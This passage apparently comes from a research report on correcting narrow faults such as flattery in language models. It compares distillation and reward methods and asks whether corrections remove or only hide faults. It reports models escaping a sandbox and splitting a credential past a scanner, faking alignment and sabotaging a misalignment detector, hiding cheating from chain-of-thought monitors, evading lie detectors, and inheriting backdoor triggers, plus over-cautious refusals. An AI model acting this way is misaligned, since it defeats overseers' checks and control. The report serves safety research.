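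A second team's results make the advantage for reasoning look less certain. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three models with OPSA and with several alternatives. One alternative, GRPO, learns from a reward, so it comes closest to applying a narrow reward model directly. Another, STAR-1, fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 selected safe answers. These are the averages over the three models.

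| Method | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.0% | 0.9% | 68.0% |
| STAR-1 | 91.0% | 21.7% | 65.4% |
| GRPO | 88.1% | 9.7% | 65.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 81.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| OPSA | 92.9% | 9.9% | 66.4% |
| EOPSA | 95.1% | 9.0% | 67.6% |

Here OPSA preserved reasoning no better than ThinkSafe. The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the discrepancy. More than half of OPSA's average advantage in the first study came from one coding test, HumanEval, on which each model gave a single answer per problem. OPSA also scored close to GRPO on all three measures, so these results give little reason to expect a hint to do much less harm than a reward.

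ThinkSafe refused the fewest harmless requests, but it also resisted the fewest harmful ones, perhaps because it changed the models less. STAR-1 did worse than OPSA on both measures, refusing twice as many harmless requests and resisting slightly fewer harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues' own method, EOPSA, tries to remove side effects from the training signal. They found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between teacher and student. Of those tokens, 71% had no obvious connection with safety and often reflected a change of style caused by the hint. EOPSA therefore trains on only about 2% of tokens, such as those where the teacher would write "But" or "Wait" and begin to question the request. It also limits the length of the student's responses until the teacher can steer a long unsafe response back to safety.

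This reduced the average loss in reasoning scores from 1.6 points with OPSA to about 0.5. The gain is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 4.4 points on single tests. The excluded tokens also affect safety, since training Qwen3-1.7B only on punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", raised its resistance to harmful requests from 54% to 76%. A developer could still try the same filter for flattery, with either a specialist or a hint-conditioned teacher, by training only on tokens where a compliment begins.

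### When a hint shortens the answers

A hint can also make the teacher worse. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a written set of safety principles, or "constitution". The student was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes images and text. Judges then compared the trained student's answers with the original model's, where a score of 50% means no change.

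On the BeaverTails-V benchmark, the student scored 64.5% for safety but only 25% for helpfulness. Its answers had become shorter, more alike and more cautious. When a user asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why many people consider them abusive. The student's answer began with a refusal and included much less about the methods.

An ordinary test for excessive refusal could miss this problem, because the same student still answered requests but gave worse answers. On another benchmark, VLGuard, it complied with 96.6% of safe requests, slightly more than the original model.

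The students' answers shared few words with the hint, so they were not copying it. Wen and colleagues found that the principles themselves pushed the teacher towards short, cautious answers. The reverse KL amplified the effect, because it strongly penalises a student for writing anything the teacher would rarely write. Adding a forward KL term, which encourages variety, raised helpfulness to 45.9% but left safety almost unchanged at 50.8%.

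They describe the problem with a simple geometric model in which safety and expressiveness are two directions of change. If training pushes the model away from unsafe answers with force F, the resulting change in expressiveness is roughly

change in expressiveness = F × ρ / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At ρ = 0 there is no side effect. At −0.3, a third of the push turns into a loss of expressiveness, and at −0.6 nearly all of it does. A developer can't use the formula to predict which hints will have side effects, but it explains how a hint can produce short answers without containing an instruction to be brief. A hint against flattery could have a similar effect if the model's friendlier answers also tend to be its fuller ones.

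Wen and colleagues' remedy, COPSD, recalibrates the teacher before distillation by fine-tuning it, with the principles in its context, on two kinds of answers. On general questions, it learns to reproduce the original model's answers so that it keeps its usual style. On safety questions, it learns from safe answers that stronger models wrote and the original model rewrote. The team selects rewrites that match the original model's usual length. The recalibrated teacher then trains the student on-policy.

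| Qwen3-VL-4B | Safety against original | Helpfulness against original | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Teacher with principles only | 64.5% | 25.0% | 96.6% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| COPSD | 77.8% | 81.3% | 94.8% |

The first two columns come from BeaverTails-V and the last from VLGuard. COPSD also harmed visual maths less than GRPO did. It lowered the model's score on the MathVista benchmark by 2.1 points, from 74.8%, while GRPO lowered it by 17.5. On two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, GRPO lowered the score by about 5 points and COPSD by 0 to 3.

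The distilled model did much better on these figures than the one trained on a reward, but the two were not equally cautious. GRPO produced the safer model on four of the other five safety benchmarks, in one case by 14 points, and its greater caution may explain some of its losses. COPSD also used text from stronger models, which probably accounts for part of its gain in helpfulness.

When Wen and colleagues left the original model's own answers out of the teacher's fine-tuning, the student's MathVista score fell from 72.7% to 64.6%. Training the teacher for five passes over the data instead of two lowered the student's BeaverTails-V safety score from 77.8% to 55.7%. Recalibration therefore needs its own tests, which removes some of the simplicity that makes a hint attractive.

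### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code alone can make it express malicious views on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice has a similar effect. This matters for corrections because training a model on one narrow behaviour can also change others.

A model trained on bad medical advice can achieve a lower training loss with the broad rule "give bad advice" than with the narrow rule "give bad advice on medical questions", even though the narrow rule fits the data exactly. Suppose a model following the broad rule gives each token in the bad answers a probability of 0.9. Its average loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. A model following the narrow rule must also recognise medical questions. Suppose it does so 95% of the time, giving the token a probability of 0.95 when it succeeds and 0.05 when it fails. Its average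 probability is slightly higher, at 0.905, but its average loss is 0.20. The logarithm penalises a few confident mistakes more than many small ones, so training favours the broad rule, which doesn't depend on recognising medical questions.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule for one dataset. As the hypothesis would predict, they found no strong run that behaved better on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss.

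Flattery could spread in the same way from harmless data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The user was always right, so the model always agreed. The model got better at maths, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could have corrected, primarily in maths but also about capital cities and medicine.

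Correcting sycophancy can easily make a model too quick to disagree. If the user is wrong in every training example, the model may learn to contradict people even when they are right. A narrow reward model that only penalises agreement with false claims would not detect this, because a model that disagreed with everyone would get a perfect score.

Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways to keep such lessons from spreading. In their other experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice while using about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to preserve its good behaviour elsewhere. Mixing these examples into the training data did not help. Giving them more weight preserved good behaviour but made the model worse at the medical task. A plain KL penalty on the 300 examples and Direct Preference Optimization gave the two best trade-offs, outperforming more elaborate methods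 that restrict the model's weights or internal representations.

A likely reason is that imitation pulls the model towards the exact wording of 300 answers, whereas the KL penalty only resists drift. Using the original model as a second teacher has a similar effect to the penalty. In the maths experiment the penalty again did well, but the best result came from removing the part of each update that pointed along the gradient of the good examples. This ranking is uncertain because each method had only six runs and the error bars were wide.

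The examples also have to resemble the behaviour they protect. Azarbal and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which a model learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. They then reversed the colours only for words describing positive emotions, and the model's accuracy on every other category of word fell from 100% to zero. Adding one word from another category to the data usually restored the right answer for that word and little else. Adding five words from a category also improved accuracy on some categories not in the data. A developer who protects coding and maths while correcting flattery may therefore leave tact or encouragement unprotected.

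There is some doubt about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, and that when a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, this was largely an effect of the examples' length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes considerably with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour alongside capability, coherence and refusal, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

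Emergent misalignment comes mostly from fine-tuning on fixed examples. A narrow reward model instead scores text that the language model writes during training, and a KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes from the start. But if the training prompts all invite flattery, neither the reward nor the penalty covers how the model behaves on other prompts.

### When spread is useful

OpenAI researchers have deliberately used the spread of training effects across behaviours to improve a model. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, humility about uncertain knowledge, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They added a small share of these conversations to an ordinary mix of reinforcement learning tasks. For comparison, they trained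 the same starting model with the same amount of compute but without the added conversations.

The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, harmful advice, mental health and other subjects. If the additional data had no effect and the evaluations were independent, chance would produce about 27 improvements, and 44 would be extremely unlikely. The result suggests a broad effect, but the evaluations overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that calculation implies. The count also doesn't show how large the improvements were.

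In two further experiments, the traits spread beyond the subjects used in training. Training only on conversations about health reduced deception and reward hacking in other fields, and training without any health or science conversations still improved answers to medical questions.

The new model was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile instructions, while instructions to be more helpful worked as well as before. When the team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the medical advice of the model trained on good traits worsened only somewhat less than the comparison model's, but it kept much more of its good behaviour elsewhere. This comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might provide some of the same protection.

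These results are the best argument for changing the main reward signal even when people have complained about only one habit. Flattery may be one symptom of a general tendency to please at the expense of truth. If so, training for honesty could reduce both flattery and faults that nobody has noticed yet, while a narrow reward model that only penalises compliments would leave those other faults in place.

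The argument is weaker for other habits. Saying "goblin" too often isn't dishonest, and no obvious good trait would stop it. Broad training also gives the developer less control over what changes. Nine of the 53 evaluations did not improve, and a developer with a finished model may prefer one predictable correction to dozens of mostly favourable changes that all need checking.

### Ten failures, corrected one at a time

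*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) contains the largest set of single-failure corrections so far. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods to correct ten faults in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

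Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 75% on two benchmarks but nothing on a third scored zero. This discouraged solutions that worked on only one kind of test.

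The agents mostly adapted known methods, and 74% of their methods used text that the target model wrote. For sycophancy, 98% of methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is close to correction with a hint. For power seeking, 95% trained on preference pairs. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They also improved results on a hidden benchmark for every fault, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault, the corrected models did better in almost every case.

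To check for harm elsewhere, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school maths and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a method failed only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points.

This is a very lenient standard. The selected methods lowered instruction following for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and every one passed. The correction for reward hacking also lowered maths scores by 10 points. Any one drop in instruction following could be chance, but if the tests were independent, ten drops out of ten would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries. Some of the ten corrections started from the same model, so the true odds are less extreme. Even so, these results don't support Anthropic's statement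 that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

One of the agents' proposals suggests why instruction-following got worse. To make a model honest under pressure, a developer can train it to give the same answer whether or not the user adds a bribe or a false claim. The model may then learn to ignore anything the user adds, including a request for three bullet points. To prevent this, the proposal paired examples that differed only in whether the added claim was true, and included harmless formatting requests that the model had to obey. The best human proposal for the same fault included similar controls, because its author expected that training on false claims alone would produce a model that automatically contradicts users.

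Correcting one fault can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to answer as it would without a misleading cue, can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has. They therefore changed the procedure when they used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten faults together, and they rejected any solution that significantly worsened any of them, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested. After about 60 hours, the best solution had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

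That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, so a correction can cover many behaviours without a large dataset. A developer who wants to correct one behaviour does not have to train on others as well, but should at least test whether the correction affects them.

### A fair comparison of the routes

None of these studies compares all the methods on the same unwanted behaviour, and most compare models in which training reduced the behaviour by different amounts. A fair test would compare side effects between models with equal reductions.

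A developer could take a general model that flatters in 20% of its replies and correct a separate copy with each method: a changed main reward, a narrow reward applied directly, a full-size specialist, a small specialist's policy shift, and a hint-conditioned teacher. Another copy should get the same amount of ordinary training without correction, to show which changes come from training itself. Keeping an instruction not to flatter in the original model's prompt would provide a comparison that needs no further training.

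Each route has a setting that controls its strength, such as the size of the penalty or the length of distillation. The developer would adjust that setting until every corrected model flattered in 2% of its replies to new prompts, according to a judge that none of the routes had used in training. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 replies per model. If a route can't reach 2%, the developer should compare all the models at the lowest rate that route can reach.

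The next step is to measure everything else.

| Possible side effect | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Lost capability | Maths, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and long tasks with tools |
| Over-correction | Praise for good work when the user asks for an opinion, encouragement for beginners, and flattering characters in fiction |
| Poorer answers | Length, variety and helpfulness compared with the original model's replies |
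| Avoidance | How often the model declines to comment on users' work at all |
| Spread to related traits | Warmth, agreement with correct claims, and contradiction of correct claims |
| Spread to distant traits | Deception, harmful advice, reward hacking and behaviour under other system prompts |

The tests include one for avoidance because Cursor's Composer learned to escape penalties by asking questions instead of editing code. For traits that need a judge, the developer should use at least two judges and compare answers of similar length, because the choice of judge or a difference in length can make a trait appear to change when it hasn't.

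The original and corrected models should answer the same questions, because detecting a drop in accuracy then takes fewer of them. If a correction changes whether the answer is right on 10% of questions, about 2,000 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop in accuracy. With different questions for each model, and accuracy around 70%, the developer would need about 8,000 per model. Both numbers are far above the 200 or 300 in the Anthropic study. Among 50 such measures, two or three would show a significant change by chance alone, so the developer should repeat any surprising result on new questions.

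Each route also needs several training runs, because Wong and colleagues found that reordering the data could change whether a model learned to hack its reward. The developer should report the worst run as well as the average, since a route with small average side effects may occasionally produce a badly damaged model.

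## Whether the behaviour is removed or only hidden

A corrected model that flatters in only 2% of its test replies may have lost the habit. It may instead have learned to flatter in ways the judge misses, or to avoid flattery only on prompts like those in the test. The score would be the same in each case. Sceptics of narrow correction consider this ambiguity dangerous, because a developer who thinks a fault has gone will stop looking for its cause.

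### Symptoms and causes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the sceptics' case in July 2026, in response to an OpenAI report on an unreleased model. OpenAI had trained the model to work for long periods without giving up. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but under the task's public instructions, results were to be submitted on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and then posted to GitHub. In another case, it split an access credential in two to get it past a scanner. OpenAI suspended the model, wrote new evaluations based on these incidents, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

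Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for the suspension and for its candour, but he thinks the real fault is that the model will get round restrictions to finish a task. He writes that developers who "patch the marginal issue over and over" are "sitting on a time bomb", because more capable models will find routes that nobody has blocked.

Suppose training has taught a model to please users, so it compliments them, agrees with their false claims, plays down bad news, overrates their plans and finds reasons for whatever they already want to do. If an audit has an independent 50% chance of catching each of these five behaviours, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one. Once the developer has used narrow reward models to correct four of them, that chance falls to 50%, although the model may be as inclined to please as before.

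Audits already miss serious faults. In its 2026 assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved and renewed its efforts to fix or remove the training environments that reward them.

For a verbal tic such as saying "goblin" too often, however, removing the symptom is enough for users. The cause matters mainly because later training can bring the tic back, as happened with GPT-5.5. But even a harmless tic can be a useful clue. OpenAI found a faulty reward by investigating this one, and an early narrow correction might have ended that search.

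A narrow correction is riskier when the model could achieve the same result by other means.

| Behaviour | What a narrow correction may leave behind |
|---|---|
| Verbal tic or stock opening | Nothing that matters to users |
| Mistaken call to a nonexistent tool | Poor knowledge of the available tools |
| Invalid tool call that avoids a penalty, as at Cursor | The incentive to avoid difficult tasks |
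| Compliments | Other ways of pleasing users |
| Cheating, deception or evading restrictions | A readiness to do the same where detection is unlikely |

Correcting a model's flattering compliments may remove its wider tendency to please or only hide it, so the developer should measure how often the model agrees with false claims before and after the correction. If it agrees just as often afterwards, the wider tendency is still there.

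### When a penalty teaches concealment

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for stating bad intentions can teach it to hide them. The company trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and lowered its reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

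In this experiment, the monitor could see the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the penalty applied only to a sign of the fault. A narrow reward model for flattery has an advantage because it scores the reply, where the flattery occurs, but it can still penalise only the flattery it detects. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that near-zero scores from a monitor used in training were compatible with both limited and almost total cheating. They conclude that developers need a separate check of the behaviour.

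Concealment is not inevitable, and *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) investigated when it occurs. Cundy and Gleave trained small Llama models to answer questions from people such as company executives, with the facts in the prompt. A lie detector based on the model's activations helped label the training data. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2.

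With GRPO, some models learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. The models were honest instead when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Models trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and so explores less, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

These results support keeping a KL penalty when training a specialist, but Cundy and Gleave's reference model was honest, and a specialist's reference model already has the unwanted behaviour. The penalty discourages the specialist from learning new ways to disguise flattery, but does nothing to remove disguised flattery that the general model already writes.

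A specialist trained only against a narrow reward model has less incentive to hide flattery than Cundy and Gleave's models had to hide lies. Those models received more reward for an undetected lie than for the truth, whereas the specialist receives the same reward for undetected flattery as for none. Adding the penalty to a main reward signal that favours flattery restores the incentive to hide it.

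Under the formula for ideal training, even an enormous penalty left flattery at just over 1% in the earlier example, where the scorer missed 5% of flattering replies. If the developer adds the same penalty to a main reward that scores flattering replies 0.1 higher than other replies, with β at 0.05, undetected flattery rises to about 9% after one round of training and 41% after a second round that starts from the resulting model. The scorer would detect no flattery at all. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and a real specialist could still discover new disguises by chance.

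### Corrected in one setting only

A correction can also fail on prompts unlike those used to train it. Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production.

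According to the abstract quoted in Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the model learned to cheat and also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. When it worked on the code for the study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its own misalignment.

The researchers then gave the model standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Anyone who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

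Three other measures were effective: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that learning to cheat doesn't also teach it to misbehave in general. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help.

Mowshowitz takes the result as evidence that fixing a fault in one set of situations doesn't fix it in others. He accepts that covering every kind of task the developer cares about would work for now, but calls it a terrible long-term strategy. More varied safety training did succeed, so the case for narrow correction is somewhat stronger than he suggests, at least for faults that appear in a limited range of tasks.

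To correct flattery across all of a model's uses, the prompts for both the specialist and the distillation need to include code reviews, progress reports and long agentic tasks. Suppose 60% of a model's use is chat, and a correction reduces flattery from 20% to 2% in chat but leaves it at 20% elsewhere. The overall rate is then 9.2%, but a test that uses only chat prompts would give 2%.

### Testing what good behaviour depends on

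A model may behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The test changes those beliefs and measures the effect. The team fine-tunes two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy learns that the grader rewards a behaviour, f, while the developer opposes it. The second learns the reverse. Both copies then attempt the same tasks, and the measure is

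gap = R(grader favours f, developer opposes f) − R(grader opposes f, developer favours f)

where R is how often the behaviour occurs. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents have to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things. In early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that others wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users could look like one trying to please the grader. The team also avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose the answer they think the evaluator wants.

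One experiment tested an early and a late checkpoint from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
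|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and rose about 68-fold at the late one. If the late checkpoint had been tested for honesty while it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it would have looked far more trustworthy than the early one.

The team tested the method on models it had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. Training a model to hack its rewards raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

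Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes about the grader. For example, penalising the late checkpoint for breaking promises might teach it that this grader checks promises.

A developer could use the same method to test a correction for flattery. One copy of the corrected model would be trained on documents saying that graders reward compliments and users dislike them, and another on documents saying the reverse. If both copies flattered about 2% of the time, the correction would not seem to depend on beliefs about the grader. Rates of 30% and 1% would show that it did. The developer should also test the uncorrected model the same way, because documents about a behaviour can make it more or less common regardless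 of what they say about the grader. In the promise experiment, both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises.

Højmark and colleagues did not try the test on a narrow correction. Their experiments mostly covered coding tasks, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs when they needed them. The test checks whether a model would behave well even if it expected a reward for behaving badly. That matters for deception or cheating, but the test is probably too much work for a verbal tic.

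### What distillation passes on

The general model never trains against the narrow reward model during distillation, so it is not directly rewarded for unwanted behaviour that the reward model misses. But if the specialist has learned a subtler form of that behaviour, such as treating weak arguments with undeserved respect instead of giving open compliments, the general model may copy it. This is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have tested it on a narrow correction, but several come close.

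Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, showed that on-policy distillation can pass on faults even when the prompts are harmless. The teacher was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to give bad answers, such as harmful medical advice. The student was the original model, so the two were related in the same way as a specialist and a general model. On questions designed to reveal the fault, the teacher gave bad answers 83% of the time and the student 7%. After on-policy distillation on varied, harmless prompts, the student's rate rose to 67%. With maths problems as prompts, it rose to only about 25%.

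In an experiment with another model, the team filtered every bad answer out of the student's text before it could affect the weights, but the student became as misaligned as it did without the filter. A developer therefore can't show that a specialist is safe to distil from by checking the text used in distillation, and needs to test the specialist itself. The choice of prompts limits how much of any fault the specialist passes on.

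The same mechanism can also remove faults. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students by on-policy distillation from a well-behaved teacher, and the students' behaviour came close to the original model's, even though the prompts had nothing to do with safety.

None of these teachers had learned to hide its faults. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which the teacher did have a hidden fault. It tended to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger. The student learned to do the same, but it refused harmful requests without the trigger more often, so ordinary safety tests would have shown an improvement. However, the attackers had built the fault into the teacher and put the trigger in the distillation prompts, so the result doesn't show that such faults arise by accident.

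Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) ran the closest test of whether student models inherit their teachers' concealment, in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. The teachers were 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained to deny it. The researchers trained students, starting from the original model, on the teachers' answers to ordinary chat prompts. They then asked teachers and students about their behaviour, using three system prompts.

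| System prompt | Teachers that admitted the habit | Students that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Encouraging honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asking directly | 22% | 65% |

The students learned about the habit more readily than they learned to conceal it. But for some habits, the rate of admissions rose and then fell during training, possibly because the students learned concealment more slowly. The figures for students come from the checkpoint with the most admissions, so testing only the final model could reveal less. A developer should therefore question the student several times during distillation.

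This method works less well in other conditions. When asked directly, students with 8 billion parameters admitted the habit 18% of the time, less often than their teachers. When a different method was used to train the teachers to hide the habit, students admitted it only 7% of the time. Prasanna and colleagues distilled from text written by the teachers, so on-policy distillation might give different results.

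### Leaving a bad tendency behind

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* describes how distillation might transfer a strong model's skills without the bad tendencies it may have learned during reinforcement learning. The developer has the strong model carry out useful tasks, removes any examples of bad behaviour, and trains an earlier or weaker model on the rest.

The argument depends on the developer controlling the data. The developer may have needed environments that allowed cheating in the original training, because the model also learned useful skills there. Once the model has those skills, it can demonstrate them on tasks chosen to avoid cheating. Distillation also takes less compute than the original reinforcement learning, so the developer can try several times.

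Redwood Research lists several ways filtered distillation could fail. The filter may miss subtle examples of bad behaviour. Even harmless text may contain enough information about the teacher for the student to develop the same tendency, as the results from Askin and colleagues suggest. The original cause may also lie in something that distillation doesn't change. Redwood calls techniques of this kind only "mildly to moderately promising".

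A narrow correction does not get this benefit automatically, because its student is the general model, which already has the fault. To use Redwood's idea against flattery, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and teach that checkpoint the general model's newer skills. This takes more work than distilling a small correction, but it avoids the need to suppress the habit.

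Prasanna and colleagues tested a version of this with a harmless trait. They gave a teacher model a preference for one animal, removed every answer that mentioned the animal, and trained a Llama student on the remaining chat and maths answers. The student improved at maths but also named that animal as its favourite 34% of the time. Training on 1,000 examples 16 times each, instead of 16,000 examples once, reduced this to 2% and kept the gain in maths. Inoculation prompting also worked, but only if the prompt named the preference precisely. This requirement is a serious drawback when the fault is unknown, but a developer correcting flattery can name it.

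### Keeping a detector out of training

The simplest precaution is to keep a second detector that is never used in training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz argues against training on the signals used to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI gives similar advice about the chain of thought. For flattery, the second detector could be a group of human labellers or a judge built from different data. It should differ from the narrow reward model in more than its random initialisation, because similar detectors are likely to miss the same cases.

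Suppose the narrow reward model and the held-out detector each flag flattery in 20% of replies before the correction. If the narrow reward model then flags 1% and the held-out detector 2%, flattery has probably become rare. If the held-out detector still flags 12%, the specialist has mostly learned to flatter in ways the narrow reward model misses.

The developer also has to avoid using the held-out detector to choose between models. Training 20 specialists and releasing the one with the lowest score on that detector favours models that happen to fool it, even though the detector never affected any model's weights. The developer can use one detector for training, another for choosing a checkpoint and a third for the final test. The third loses its value if the developer keeps revising the correction until a model passes.

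### Correcting after the fault

Another proposal, "Add, don't replace", leaves the original behaviour alone and trains the model to correct it afterwards. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of a model's replies. Training the model against the monitor could reduce this to 1%, but the developer would not know whether the fault had gone. Under the proposal, the developer instead asks the model to try again without the fault whenever the monitor flags a reply. Only the second attempt earns a reward from the monitor, and the update ignores the first attempt's tokens.

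If this works as intended, the first attempts still contain the fault 5% of the time and the monitor can still detect it. The user sees the corrected version, and the developer knows which conversations need attention. The training might also change the first attempts, in which case the developer would notice the monitor flagging fewer of them. To keep the first attempts unchanged, the developer can put the correction in a small set of additional weights and switch them on only for the second attempt.

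If a model flatters in 20% of its first attempts, a monitor that detects 95% of cases would leave undetected flattery in 1% of replies. If 5% of the second attempts still flatter, they add about 1%, bringing the total to about 2%. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the model would rewrite about 21% of its replies, compared with about 5% for a habit that appears in 2% of replies. A false alarm causes an unnecessary rewrite, but it doesn't train the model to avoid harmless replies.

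The monitor has to run all the time, and the user has to wait while it checks each reply. In agentic tasks, it must also check each action before it takes effect, because a second attempt can't restore a deleted file. A developer who has already trained a specialist could use it to write the second attempts and leave the general model's weights unchanged.
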